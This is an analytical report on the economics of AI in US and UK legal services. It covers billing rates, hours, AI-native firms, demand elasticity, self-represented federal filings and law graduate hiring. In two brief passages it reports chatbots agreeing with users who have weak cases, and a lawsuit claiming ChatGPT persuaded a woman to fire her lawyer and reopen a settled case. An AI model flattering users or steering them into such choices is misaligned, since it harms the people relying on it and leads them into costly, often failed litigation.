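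Clients may also forbid their lawyers to use AI, usually because they worry about errors or confidential information. Zhang and colleagues model this as a choice for each matter, in which the client compares the expected benefit of AI with a feared loss that grows with the amount at stake. If AI would save $5,000 and the client fears losing 0.1% of the matter's value, the client allows AI on matters worth up to $5 million. Lawyers would then have no savings from AI to pass on for the most valuable matters. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether the clients who pay most for lawyers are the ones who restrict AI.

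Clients were still putting little pressure on firms in 2025. More than 80% of senior in-house lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI, according to surveys cited by Thomson Reuters, and most clients didn't know whether their firms used it. The pressure may be growing. ComplexDiscovery's *Law Firm Rates at a Crossroads* lists rate freezes and demands for AI productivity gains among the pressures on firms' prices for 2026. It draws on data from Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to legal departments.

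Associates' average rate at firms ranked 151st to 200th fell from $434 to $390 an hour, according to newer Wolters Kluwer figures reported by ComplexDiscovery (2026). The 10.2% drop was the largest in the data and came mostly from corporate and real estate work, much of which is routine. The drop is consistent with clients demanding a share of the savings, but a change in which associates did the work could also explain it.

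### Revenue, rates and hours since 2025

Revenue at the 100 largest US firms rose 13.0% in 2025 to $178.95 billion, according to LawFuel's *$12 Million Paydays, a $10 Billion Firm, and Biglaw's Best Run* (2026). Zhang and colleagues compare this with Thomson Reuters data on 50 of those firms, whose billable hours rose only 0.1% while their rates rose about 9%. Together, rates and hours account for revenue growth of a little over 9%. The 13.0% figure is higher partly because it covers all 100 firms, their foreign offices and fees not charged by the hour.

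Cheaper firms gained more work. Midsize firms, which Thomson Reuters defines as those outside the top 200, increased their hours by nearly 5% in the second half of the year. ABA Journal's *Revenue, billing rates and demand all up at law firms in 2025* reports that hours rose 3.5% and standard rates 9.6% across the firms surveyed by the bank Wells Fargo. The finding that the largest firms' hours were flat therefore depends on the sample, but in both data sets higher rates produced most of the revenue growth.

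The boom continued into 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) shows rates up 7.0% and hours up 2.7% from a year earlier. Thomson Reuters also reports that hours grew 2.6% at midsize firms and 1.2% at the 100 largest. Large firms' revenue rose an average of 12.4% in the first half of the year, though clients took longer to pay, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026).

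AI probably explains little of the rise in rates. Firms' rates had already grown by 6.5% in 2024, and by mid-2025 they were 122% above their 2006 level, according to Thomson Reuters. Trade wars, new regulation and private equity deals brought in work in 2025. Law firm leaders rarely cited AI as a reason to charge more, and worried instead about justifying their existing rates.

### Why rising rates don't prove that nothing got cheaper

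Clients can gain from AI even when average hourly rates rise, because the bill also depends on how many hours the work takes. If the firm in the worked example saves 30 junior hours and raises all its rates by 10%, the bill still falls from $60,000 to $52,800. The client pays $7,200 (12%) less, which is 60% of the $12,000 those hours would have cost at the old rates.

Clients can also pay less by changing firms. In the year to mid-2025, the average firm's rates rose 7.4%, but Thomson Reuters found that most groups of clients were paying less per hour.

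| Client's annual revenue | Change in hourly rate paid for partners | Change in hourly rate paid for associates |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 million | +2.3% | −2.0% |
| $500 million to $2 billion | −5.1% | −6.1% |
| $2 billion to $10 billion | −4.5% | −5.3% |
| Over $10 billion | −12.2% | −7.0% |

Thomson Reuters' explanation is that clients moved work to cheaper firms. A modest shift can offset rate increases. Suppose a company buys 60% of its hours from a firm that charges $1,000 an hour and 40% from one that charges $600, for an average of $840. The expensive firm then raises its rate by 9% and the cheaper one by 6%. If the company moves 15 of every 100 hours it buys to the cheaper firm, its average stays at about $840.

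List prices are an even less reliable guide to what clients pay. Thomson Reuters grouped firms by how they discount and write off their work. One group had an average standard rate of $1,021 an hour but collected $580, while another had a standard rate of $714 and collected $576.

Average hourly rates across a group of firms don't show the price of a particular kind of work, so they can't establish whether clients are paying less for it. A drop in the hourly rate clients pay isn't enough to credit AI either. Clients were moving work to cheaper firms before they had language models, and a lower price from a different firm may have nothing to do with software.

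### Why a premium firm may charge more as it loses work

In Zhang and colleagues' model of a premium law firm, introduced earlier, AI could lower some prices and raise others. When a cheaper firm improves, it draws away the most price-sensitive work, and the premium firm then risks losing less business if it charges more for the rest. Makers of brand-name drugs face a similar choice when generic copies arrive.

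The earlier example gave only the most profitable markup per hour. Adding volumes shows the effect on the whole firm. Suppose the firm sells 100,000 hours a year at $1,000 each, and each hour costs it $500 to supply. As before, each $1 increase in the hourly price loses the firm 0.3% of the price-sensitive work and 0.1% of the rest.

| | Before cheaper firms improve | Afterwards, at the old rate | Afterwards, at the most profitable rate |
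|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,167 |
| Price-sensitive hours | 50,000 | 23,300 | 14,100 |
| Other hours | 50,000 | 50,000 | 42,300 |
| Revenue | $100 million | $73.3 million | $65.8 million |
| Profit | $50 million | $36.6 million | $37.6 million |

The firm raises its rate by 17% and bills 44% fewer hours. The higher rate recovers only $1 million of the $13.4 million in profit that the firm lost to its competitors.

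The model can therefore help explain rising rates but not the largest firms' record profits. Their profit per lawyer was 53.7% higher in 2025 than in 2019, according to Thomson Reuters, while the firm in the example is worse off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that overall market growth can keep a premium firm busy even as its share falls. Demand that was strong for other reasons must account for much of the increase in profits.

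The result also holds only if the cheaper firm keeps its fee unchanged, clients send out a fixed total amount of work, and the premium firm charges everyone the same rate. Clients who forbid AI must be less sensitive to price than those who allow it. The premium firm's own use of AI must also stay the same, because adopting more could raise or lower its best price. The fixed fee is the least realistic assumption, since midsize firms raised their rates by 6.0% in the year to mid-2025.

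Average rates can rise in this situation even if no client pays more. Suppose the firm charges $1,200 for its most demanding work and $800 for the rest, in equal amounts. If the firm loses two thirds of the cheaper work, what remains is a quarter of the total, and the average rate rises from $1,000 to $1,100. In published rate data, this looks the same as a real price increase.

Some evidence from 41 large firms fits the model. Firms whose associates reported the strongest use of AI averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million at firms where associates reported the weakest use. Firms that compete on price may have more reason to adopt AI. However, associates' opinions are a rough measure of how much a firm uses it.

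Other evidence shows no clear role for AI. Zhang and colleagues did not find that hours fell fastest after 2022 in the kinds of law where AI performs best, which is the pattern to expect if AI were driving clients away from large firms. AI scores relatively well on patent and tax work, but hours in both were already falling before language models became widely available. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot identify from their data how much AI contributed to the changes in rates and hours.

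### Whether clients take the work in-house

A client could also keep the saving by doing the work itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the decision with a simple formula. Maintaining an in-house team for one kind of work has a fixed yearly cost *F*, and each piece of work costs *c* to do internally and *p* to buy. Doing it internally pays off above this number of pieces a year:

*F* ÷ (*p* − *c*)

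If an in-house legal team has a fixed cost of $200,000 a year, and a contract costs $300 to review internally and $2,300 at a law firm, the company needs at least 100 contracts a year for the team to break even. AI could halve the fixed cost and reduce the internal cost per contract to $100, which would lower the threshold to about 45. But if the law firm also uses AI and charges only $500, the threshold rises to 250.

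So far, lawyers have not moved to in-house jobs in greater numbers since language models came into wide use. The share of US private-sector lawyers working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but only to 29.0% by 2024. A 2013 change in how the census classified industries may account for part of the earlier rise. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire noticeably more in-house lawyers than other industries.

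These figures count lawyers, and each lawyer may now be doing more work. A legal department that uses AI to review its own contracts would send less work to law firms without hiring anyone. The data also end in 2024, before AI systems could complete long legal assignments. They rule out a large early move of lawyers to jobs with clients, but they are little evidence of where routine work is going in 2026.

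### When opponents match each other's effort

Curl and colleagues argue that legal outcomes may stay expensive even if every legal task becomes cheap. They distinguish the output of legal work, such as a motion or a contract, from the outcome a client wants, such as a favourable settlement. The outcome of a lawsuit depends on how one side's work compares with the other's. If both sides use AI to file more and better motions, neither gains an advantage, and both may spend as much as before.

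In the economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests, this effect can cancel the savings entirely. Suppose two equally matched sides are fighting over $1 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each does best by spending a quarter of the amount at stake, or $250,000, whatever a unit of effort costs. If AI halves the cost of a motion, each side files twice as many, so the odds stay even and the bills don't change. Real disputes can cost more. A 2017 survey cited by Curl and colleagues put the typical cost of a patent case worth less than $1 million at $500,000 for each side.

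Effort-matching is bad for clients but good for junior lawyers. If software halves the hours needed for each motion but the number of motions doubles, juniors work as many hours on the case as before. The share of hours saved (*a*) is 50% on each motion but zero on the whole case. A timed test of a single task can't detect the extra motions.

The spread of digital documents in discovery provides suggestive historical evidence. Large companies' average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues concede that they can't say how much of the increase digital documents caused. Companies may simply have faced more or larger lawsuits.

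One reply is that courts can limit how much work each side does. If a judge allows each side one 25-page brief, cheaper drafting lowers the cost because neither side can respond by writing more. US rules also require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. Curl and colleagues answer that judges may allow broader discovery once each document costs less to review.

Another reply is that many cases have no real opponent. More than 70% of defendants in debt collection cases lose by default because they never respond, so a creditor who files more cheaply keeps the saving. The extra work may also help courts reach better decisions, in which case clients get higher quality for the same price. But a client who wanted to settle a dispute cheaply may not value that improvement.

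### Contracts

The effort-matching argument is weaker for contracts than for lawsuits, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss. Both sides of a contract usually want the deal, and a lawyer can, for example, suggest a payment schedule that helps the buyer without hurting the seller. Some legal work, such as estate planning, usually has no opposing side, and Curl and colleagues accept that effort-matching doesn't apply there.

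The average US merger agreement nevertheless grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Lawyers may have added terms to outmanoeuvre each other, but law professor John Coates argues that the longer agreements dealt with new legal risks. If Coates is right, clients received more protection for their money. AI makes it easy to add even more terms, which the other side then has to consider.

Routine contracts may work differently from mergers. General Legal, a US law firm built around AI, says that when it returns a contract within an hour, the other side often answers in days instead of weeks. Its co-founder JP Mohler attributes this to the other side's embarrassment at being slower, in Artificial Lawyer's *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?* (2026). This is one firm's impression, but it suggests that opposing lawyers can match each other's speed as well as their volume of work, and faster work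 benefits both clients.

### The time people still need

Even if drafting were cheap and unlimited, judges would still have to decide cases and companies would still have to understand what they sign. Curl and colleagues expect these tasks to become the main constraint wherever opponents don't use up all the time AI saves. They cite law professor Yonathan Arbel's rough prediction that AI could multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Judges would then take longer over each dispute or delegate more of their work, and a client who waits years for a ruling is harmed by the delay even if the legal fees are low.

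If this argument is right, the possible saving is limited but not eliminated. If people must still do a quarter of the work on a contract, AI can cut the time by up to three quarters, which would greatly reduce most clients' bills. How much checking people should do is partly a choice, and many people already accept privacy policies without reading them. Curl and colleagues say that their case for keeping people involved is a view about what is valuable, not a factual prediction, so some clients may well choose less review and a lower price.

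### Law firms built around AI

Client savings are easiest to see at firms that charge a fixed price for a defined piece of work. General Legal charges $500 to review and negotiate a commercial contract. The fee covers every round of changes until signature, and an experienced lawyer reviews each agreement, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months* (2026). On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the firm guarantees to return each draft within three hours. Its competitor Crosby typically charges about $400 per review, according to the research firm Sacra. Norm Ai's *We build the interface between law and AI* promises prices tied to outcomes and says clients benefit as repeatable work becomes cheaper, but gives no prices.

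Mohler estimates that a traditional firm spends eight to ten hours on a master services agreement, the main contract between a company and a supplier, and that General Legal's lawyers spend about 2.2. Nine hours at $390, the average associate rate at lower-ranked firms, would cost $3,510. General Legal charges $500, which is $3,010 (86%) less. The time saved is worth $2,652 at the $390 rate, so pass-through, the client's saving divided by the value of the time saved, is about 113%. It exceeds 100% because General Legal's price also works out to a lower hourly rate, about $227.

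That comparison overstates the savings on simple contracts. If an associate could review a confidentiality agreement in an hour, the review would cost $390, which is less than General Legal's flat fee. The estimate of eight to ten hours also comes from General Legal itself.

Whether these prices will last is uncertain. Mohler puts the profit margin at 40% to 50% per contract and says one lawyer can handle 300 to 600 contracts a year. At $500 each, a lawyer would bring in $150,000 to $300,000. The lower figure would barely cover an experienced lawyer's salary, so the margin probably depends on each lawyer handling close to 600 contracts a year. Investors had put $11.5 million into the firm by March 2026, which would allow it to charge unsustainably low prices for a while. Mohler expects better models to cut lawyers' time to a few minutes per draft, which would make the price easier to sustain.

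These firms are still tiny. In March, General Legal's revenue was running at about $1 million a year, less than a thousandth of one percent of what the 100 largest firms earn. A few months later it had some 400 clients, according to LawNext. Most of these clients are start-ups that need many similar contracts and may not have had a regular law firm before. Rules on who may own a law firm also slow the spread of such businesses. Arizona, however, allows owners who are not lawyers, and the International Bar Association's *The AI-native law firm* names Eudia Counsel as one AI-based firm operating there.

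General Legal's low prices create no work for junior lawyers. Mohler says the firm hires associates with five to eight years' experience at large firms, or in-house lawyers with ten years or more, because each of them must be able to approve a contract alone. In the basic calculation, *a* is 100% for junior lawyers at such a firm, so their hours would not recover however many more contracts it handled.

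## Whether cheaper legal help brings in new work

Some of General Legal's start-up clients may be buying legal help for the first time, so a low price can bring in new work. How much depends on the elasticity *ε*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. In the earlier example, junior lawyers' hours held steady only if *ε* was about 3.1. The few estimates for legal services as a whole are well below that. The clearest change since language models spread is in the number of people who go to court without a lawyer.

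### Why unmet need is not demand

The best-known measure of unmet need comes from *The Justice Gap* (2022), a survey of more than 5,000 adults by the Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of free civil legal help in the United States. Low-income people got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil problems that seriously affected them. Typical problems involved debts, housing, health care and benefits. In England and Wales, a 2019–20 survey for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, led to an estimate that 3.6 million adults a year have an unmet legal need in a dispute.

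Demand is the amount of help people would buy at a given price, and it is much smaller than need. Low-income Americans looked for legal help with only 25% of their serious problems. For 74% of all their problems, they thought a lawyer couldn't help or weren't sure. Among people who did not seek help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason.

Even people in families of four with incomes of at least $111,001 a year sought legal help for only 32% of their serious legal problems, and they got too little help for 78%. They were about as likely as poorer people to think a lawyer couldn't help. If a much higher income raises the share of problems for which people seek help from 25% to only 32%, lower prices alone would probably leave most legal problems without a lawyer. A chatbot that tells tenants when they have a claim could make more difference than lower prices.

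Legal aid is an exception, because it is free and organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of eligible applicants. The Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* puts the cost of serving everyone at $2.1 billion, compared with $979 million to continue at the present level. If software halved the cost of each case, the smaller budget would cover almost everyone, and the same staff could help about twice as many people. But $979 million is less than 1% of what American households spend on legal services.

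### Estimates of price elasticity

A table from the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, puts the short-run elasticity of demand for legal services at 0.4. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut would raise purchases by about 4%. In the worked example, cutting the bill by 20% would bring in only 9% more matters, and junior hours would fall by 45%.

Buyers usually respond more strongly when they have time to adjust. The same table gives gasoline an elasticity of 0.2 in the short run and 0.7 in the long run. If legal services followed that ratio, their long-run elasticity would be 1.4, still less than half of what junior lawyers need. This is a rough guide at best, since it uses one elasticity for all legal services, from divorces to mergers.

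Higher estimates of elasticity often describe a single firm rather than the whole market. *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets* (Schroeter, Smith and Cox, 1987) used lawyers' fees in 17 US metropolitan areas to study how advertising affects the elasticity each firm faces. Suppose a firm that writes 100 wills a year cuts its price by 10% and gains 30 clients, of whom 26 would have gone to a competitor and four would have had no will. The firm's elasticity is 3. If every firm cut its price by 10%, each would gain only the four new clients, so the market's *ε* is 0.4.

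Consumers may be more sensitive to price than the 0.4 estimate implies. According to Legal Evolution (2018), the price of legal services rose faster than other consumer prices, yet legal services' share of the basket used to measure US inflation fell from 0.435% in 1987 to 0.245% in 2016. If *ε* were below 1, the relative price rise should have increased that share. But demand may also have fallen for other reasons, such as the spread of do-it-yourself forms.

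### What happened when prices changed before

Online legal document services are the closest precedent for AI legal help. LegalZoom and Rocket Lawyer set up companies cheaply and charge extra for a lawyer's advice. Their sales don't measure *ε*, because some customers would otherwise have hired a lawyer and others would have done without one.

Conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house, is also a poor test of whether lower prices bring in new work. England and Wales ended solicitors' monopoly on it in the 1980s, so buyers could choose a specialist conveyancer instead. But few people move house because the legal fee is £200 lower, so cheaper conveyancing mostly saves money for people who were going to move anyway.

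Employment tribunal fees give clearer evidence. In July 2013 the British government began charging workers up to £1,200 to bring a claim, which had been free. Legal Action Group's *Workers priced out of justice* (2017) reports that claims by individual workers fell 66% in a year, from 53,844 to 18,480. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in July 2017. Legal Action Group's *Large increase in employment tribunal single claims* reports that individual claims rose that quarter to 7,042, from a steady level of about 4,200.

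Tribunal judges thought low-value claims had fallen most, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. Even the lower fee of £390 was often more than a worker hoped to recover. People with small claims can therefore be very sensitive to an upfront cost. But the episode can't be used to estimate *ε* for lawyers, because the fee was for filing a claim and many workers file without a lawyer.

### The rise in self-representation

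AI also reduces the upfront effort of writing a complaint to open a lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues model how this affects people's choice between hiring a lawyer, suing without one (proceeding pro se) and giving up.

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and gives a 50% chance of winning, while suing alone takes $2,000 worth of effort and gives a 20% chance. Suing alone is the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and about $26,700. If AI halves the effort, the range widens to between $5,000 and $30,000. People with claims of $5,000 to $10,000 sue alone instead of giving up, and people with claims of $26,700 to $30,000 sue alone instead of hiring a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, call these groups entrants and switchers. Both add to the number of self-filed cases, but only switchers reduce the work lawyers get.

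The share of non-prisoner federal civil cases with a self-represented party has risen sharply since 2023. Zhang and colleagues found that it stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from fiscal 2005 to 2022, then went from 11.4% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They studied 89 of the 94 federal districts, leaving out four territories and a Florida district that had received several hundred thousand near-identical claims over military earplugs. Almost all of the increase is among plaintiffs. Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

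To rule out changes in the courts, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases would affect both groups, but most prisoners can't use ChatGPT. By 2025, the self-representation rate outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' rate. The rate outside prison rose by only 5.2 points after 2022, and the estimate is larger mainly because the prisoners' rate fell. The prisoners' rate had already been falling by about 0.2 points a year, and adjusting for the earlier trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

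The same calculation for years before 2022 gives results between −3.2 and +0.8 points, so 6.6 is far outside that range. But the estimate was only 0.3 points in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024, so most of the effect appeared in 2025 and is harder to separate from anything else that happened that year.

The type of suit is a further clue. The table gives the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in Zhang and colleagues' case records.

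| Type of suit | Average, 2010–2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The largest increases in the table are in suits where the plaintiff has to write a complaint. Self-representation fell in social security appeals, where most people have a representative and the law caps the representative's fees. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where a claim is a one-page form.

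### How much of the rise AI explains

Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, and Shah and Levy suspect the rate among self-represented people is higher. They also found that the number of self-filed cases in 2025 exceeded the highest earlier annual total in all but six states, which makes a local cause unlikely.

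This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused people to sue. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that people now use AI to write everything, so finding it in complaints doesn't show that they wouldn't have sued without it. He suggests rising consumer debt as another possible cause. He also notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last deep recession.

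The comparison with prisoners doesn't resolve the objection about debt, because prisoners are largely cut off from both AI and the consumer economy. Causes other than AI can also have large effects. In immigration cases, self-representation rose by 17 points between 2022 and 2025, mostly because detained immigrants filed petitions during an enforcement surge.

The size of the increase is the best reason to think AI matters. Self-represented cases in the 89 districts grew by 86% in three years, several times the increase Tashea cites for a six-year period. The growth has continued. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports 29,323 filings in 2026 as of May, compared with 41,490 in all of fiscal 2025. AI probably explains a large part of this growth, but nobody has measured how much.

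### More complaints, few wins

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases. It flagged complaints that scored high on three features of AI writing: even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that language models favour. After adjusting for complaints that would have scored high even before ChatGPT, AI accounted for about 14% of the complaints not written on a court form.

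The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. The plaintiffs' win rates, 6.4% in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others, can't be reliably compared because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. Many recent cases are still open and may turn out differently.

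Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share that judges dismissed rose from 60% to 63%. The two results are compatible, because a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher for one complaint in seven would raise the overall rate by about one point.

Cohen-Sasson argues that AI has removed two filters on weak cases. Writing a complaint used to take so much work that people with weak cases gave up, and a lawyer might have told them their case was weak, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. Even so, more people now get something from suing. Shah and Levy report that settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900.

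The new plaintiffs are not mainly from the low-income group that the Legal Services Corporation surveyed. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Total need among the poorest may therefore have changed little.

### Counting self-filed cases as lost work

Some self-filed cases are not work that lawyers have lost, because no lawyer would take them. Nan Zhong, an engineer who used AI to sue four universities over his son's rejection, told Law360 Pulse that he had first approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations. None took the case. Other people do switch from a lawyer to AI. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that an insurer is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled case.

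Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases in the 89 districts rose by 19,143, to 41,377, while cases with lawyers on both sides rose by 35,924, to 205,232. Even if every additional self-represented case would otherwise have had lawyers on both sides, self-representation would have reduced the number of fully represented cases by only about 8.5%.

People who make this mistake usually cite only the self-filed cases. Cases with lawyers are easy to include, but the change in their number depends on the starting year. They rose by 21% from 2022 but were 3% below their 2019 level. Cohen-Sasson compares averages for the whole period before ChatGPT with those after it and also finds a 3% fall. The 21% rise is therefore mostly a recovery from a low year, and is poor evidence that AI has created work for lawyers.

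Suits filed without a lawyer create some paid work, because the people and companies being sued need a defence. Strom reports that the law firm Fisher Phillips counted a 49% rise in such employment suits in 2025. A partner at the firm said they cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical claim, because the plaintiffs file more motions and demand larger settlements. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases generated 38% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days than before AI.

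The amount of work is still small. If each of the 19,143 additional cases takes 50 hours to defend, which is a guess, the total is about 957,000 hours, or a year's work for some 530 of the country's more than one million lawyers. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil cases, so the total could be many times larger if the same thing is happening there. Some of the work, such as looking up invented citations, may suit junior lawyers, but clients will not always recover the cost. One firm asked for more than $210,000 for looking up such citations and answering a self-represented plaintiff's other filings, and the judge awarded about $66,000.

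### Household spending on lawyers

Household spending on legal services has risen, though it should have fallen if people were replacing lawyers with chatbots on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues projected the slow decline of 2010–2019 forward and compared that projection with actual spending, adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Household spending compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| 2021 | +8.7% |
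| 2022 | +8.9% |
| 2023 | +6.6% |
| 2024 | +6.9% |
| 2025 | +12.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the 2025 gap already existed in 2022, before most people had used a language model, so AI can't have caused that part. The jump in 2025 coincided with the largest rise in self-representation. This is consistent with AI bringing new people into the legal system, some of whom then hire lawyers, but divorces, house sales or inheritances could have caused the jump just as easily.

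The figures don't provide an estimate of *ε* either, because that requires a fall in price and lawyers' rates have mostly risen. But the figures do make it unlikely that self-help has replaced a large share of the legal work households pay for.

### Who may practise law and own a law firm

The law also affects whether cheap AI help reaches more people. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. A company may sell forms and general information, but if it tells a customer what to do in their case, it risks a lawsuit or prosecution for unauthorised practice of law. Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees, so a software company can't hire lawyers and sell their advice. Curl and colleagues argue that these rules may keep people from using AI for legal help and discourage new kinds of legal business.

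A few places have looser rules. Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021 and licenses paraprofessionals to handle some cases without a lawyer. Since 2020, Utah has had a "sandbox" in which approved companies may try out otherwise forbidden services while the state monitors them for harm to customers. England and Wales restrict only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, and anyone may give legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 also opened law firms there to outside owners. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator there authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts.

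In *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) argues for loosening the US rules. He says $200 an hour is too much for someone facing eviction, yet may barely cover a lawyer's rent, staff and student loans. Lawyers do far too little free work to fill the gap. Patients can see a nurse practitioner for a minor complaint, and Bibas thinks people with simple legal problems should have a similar choice.

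The case against is that clients often can't tell good legal help from bad, and a licence at least makes someone answerable for mistakes. Outside owners may also put profit ahead of clients' interests. The high dismissal rate of AI-flagged complaints gives this side some support, since a chatbot can produce a convincing document for a hopeless case. New York legislators have considered a bill to stop AI tools from giving any legal advice. But a ban would not help the many people whose only alternative is no legal help.

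Limited reforms may achieve little. Washington State licensed technicians to help with divorce and child custody, but Bibas thinks the state allowed them to do too little and may have set the training requirements too high. The state's supreme court voted in 2020 to close the programme to newcomers.

Looser rules would probably increase the legal help people get more than they increase work for lawyers. Bibas accepts that some lawyers would lose income, particularly those whose current clients can barely afford them. Paraprofessionals and software would do much of the new work, and simpler court procedures could remove the need for either. In one California county, a single small-claims courtroom handled about 5,000 cases a year, with an average wait of 57 days for a trial. Expanding such courts would help many people with small disputes but create very few jobs for law graduates.

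## Counting entry-level legal jobs

American law firms hired about 940 fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class of 2024, while total employment in the US legal sector kept reaching record highs. The drop equals less than 0.1% of the sector's 1.24 million jobs.

### What each source counts

NALP publishes the most complete count of new American lawyers. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports what that year's law graduates were doing on March 16, 2026, about ten months after most of them graduated. The count covers more than 97% of graduates from accredited US law schools, according to NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026). It includes jobs outside law, with a separate figure for jobs that require a law licence.

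The *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) from SurePoint, a company that sells software and data to law firms, covers a narrower group. It counts the associates who join the 200 highest-grossing US firms (the Am Law 200) each year, and separates new graduates from lateral hires.

The official monthly figure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Legal Services* (2026), is much broader. It covers everyone on the payroll of law firms and similar businesses, including secretaries and accountants. It excludes lawyers who are self-employed or who work in-house for employers in other industries. It doesn't separate lawyers from paralegals, or entry-level workers from experienced ones. *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the industry had about 1.237 million employees in April 2026, some 20,800 more than a year earlier.

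The table shows how much each measure changed in a year. The first four rows come from NALP and the next two from SurePoint.

| | Year before | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law graduates, classes of 2024 and 2025 | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Graduates with any job | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Graduates in law firms | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Graduates in firms of more than 500 lawyers | 7,126 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
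| New graduates joining Am Law 200 firms, 2024 and 2025 | 7,417 | 7,426 | +0.1% |
| Lateral associates joining Am Law 200 firms, 2024 and 2025 | 7,000 | 7,852 | +12.2% |
| Legal services employees, April 2025 and April 2026 | 1,216,000 | 1,237,000 | +1.7% |

### How a record rate fits with fewer jobs

NALP knew the employment status of 35,139 graduates in the class of 2025, and 92.8% of them had a job, slightly below the record of 93.4% for the class of 2024. The share with a job that requires a law licence was 84.6%, the highest since NALP introduced the category in 2001. But the class held 2,716 fewer jobs than the class of 2024.

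The rate stayed high because the class shrank almost as fast as the number of jobs. Calculating from the published rates gives about 1,930 graduates out of work in each of the two years, so a graduate's chance of finding a job barely changed. Even the number of jobs that need a licence fell, from roughly 31,900 to 29,700, in the year their share reached a record.

The most common mistake with these figures is to quote an employment rate when the question is how many jobs there are. The usual sign is a percentage given without the class size. Law360's headline *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that large firms were hiring more graduates, when the largest had just hired 7.5% fewer. Shares can mislead in the same way. Law firms took 60.9% of employed graduates, the highest share since 1990, although they hired 941 fewer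 people.

The opposite mistake, reading a lower employment rate as a collapse in jobs, may become common in a few years. SurePoint reports that the number of students starting law school rose 11% in 2025. If a class 11% larger than the class of 2025 found the same number of jobs, its employment rate would be about 84%, even though employers had cut no jobs.

When nearly all graduates find work, a job count is a weaker measure of employer demand because the size of the class limits it. If the class of 2025 had matched the previous year's 93.4% employment rate, it would have held only about 200 more jobs. Most of the fall of 2,716 jobs therefore corresponds to the smaller class, and the total is weak evidence that employers wanted fewer new graduates.

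Most of the lost jobs were outside law firms, which account for 941 of them, or about 35%. Government jobs fell by nearly 670, including just over 400 in the federal government, which froze hiring in January 2025. Public interest organisations hired about 475 fewer graduates, and judicial clerkships and business jobs each fell by roughly 295.

### Hiring at the largest firms

Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025. The number fell for the first time since the class of 2014, when these firms hired just over 3,950. It was still about two thirds higher than in 2014, and these firms now employ one in five graduates with jobs.

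A shortage of graduates is unlikely to explain the fall at these firms, because they were turning down a larger share of the students they interviewed. NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026) says that 50% to 58% of second-round interviews led to a summer job offer between 2014 and 2022. The rate has been below that range since 2023, when firms recruited most of their summer associates from the class of 2025. In 2025 it was 47%.

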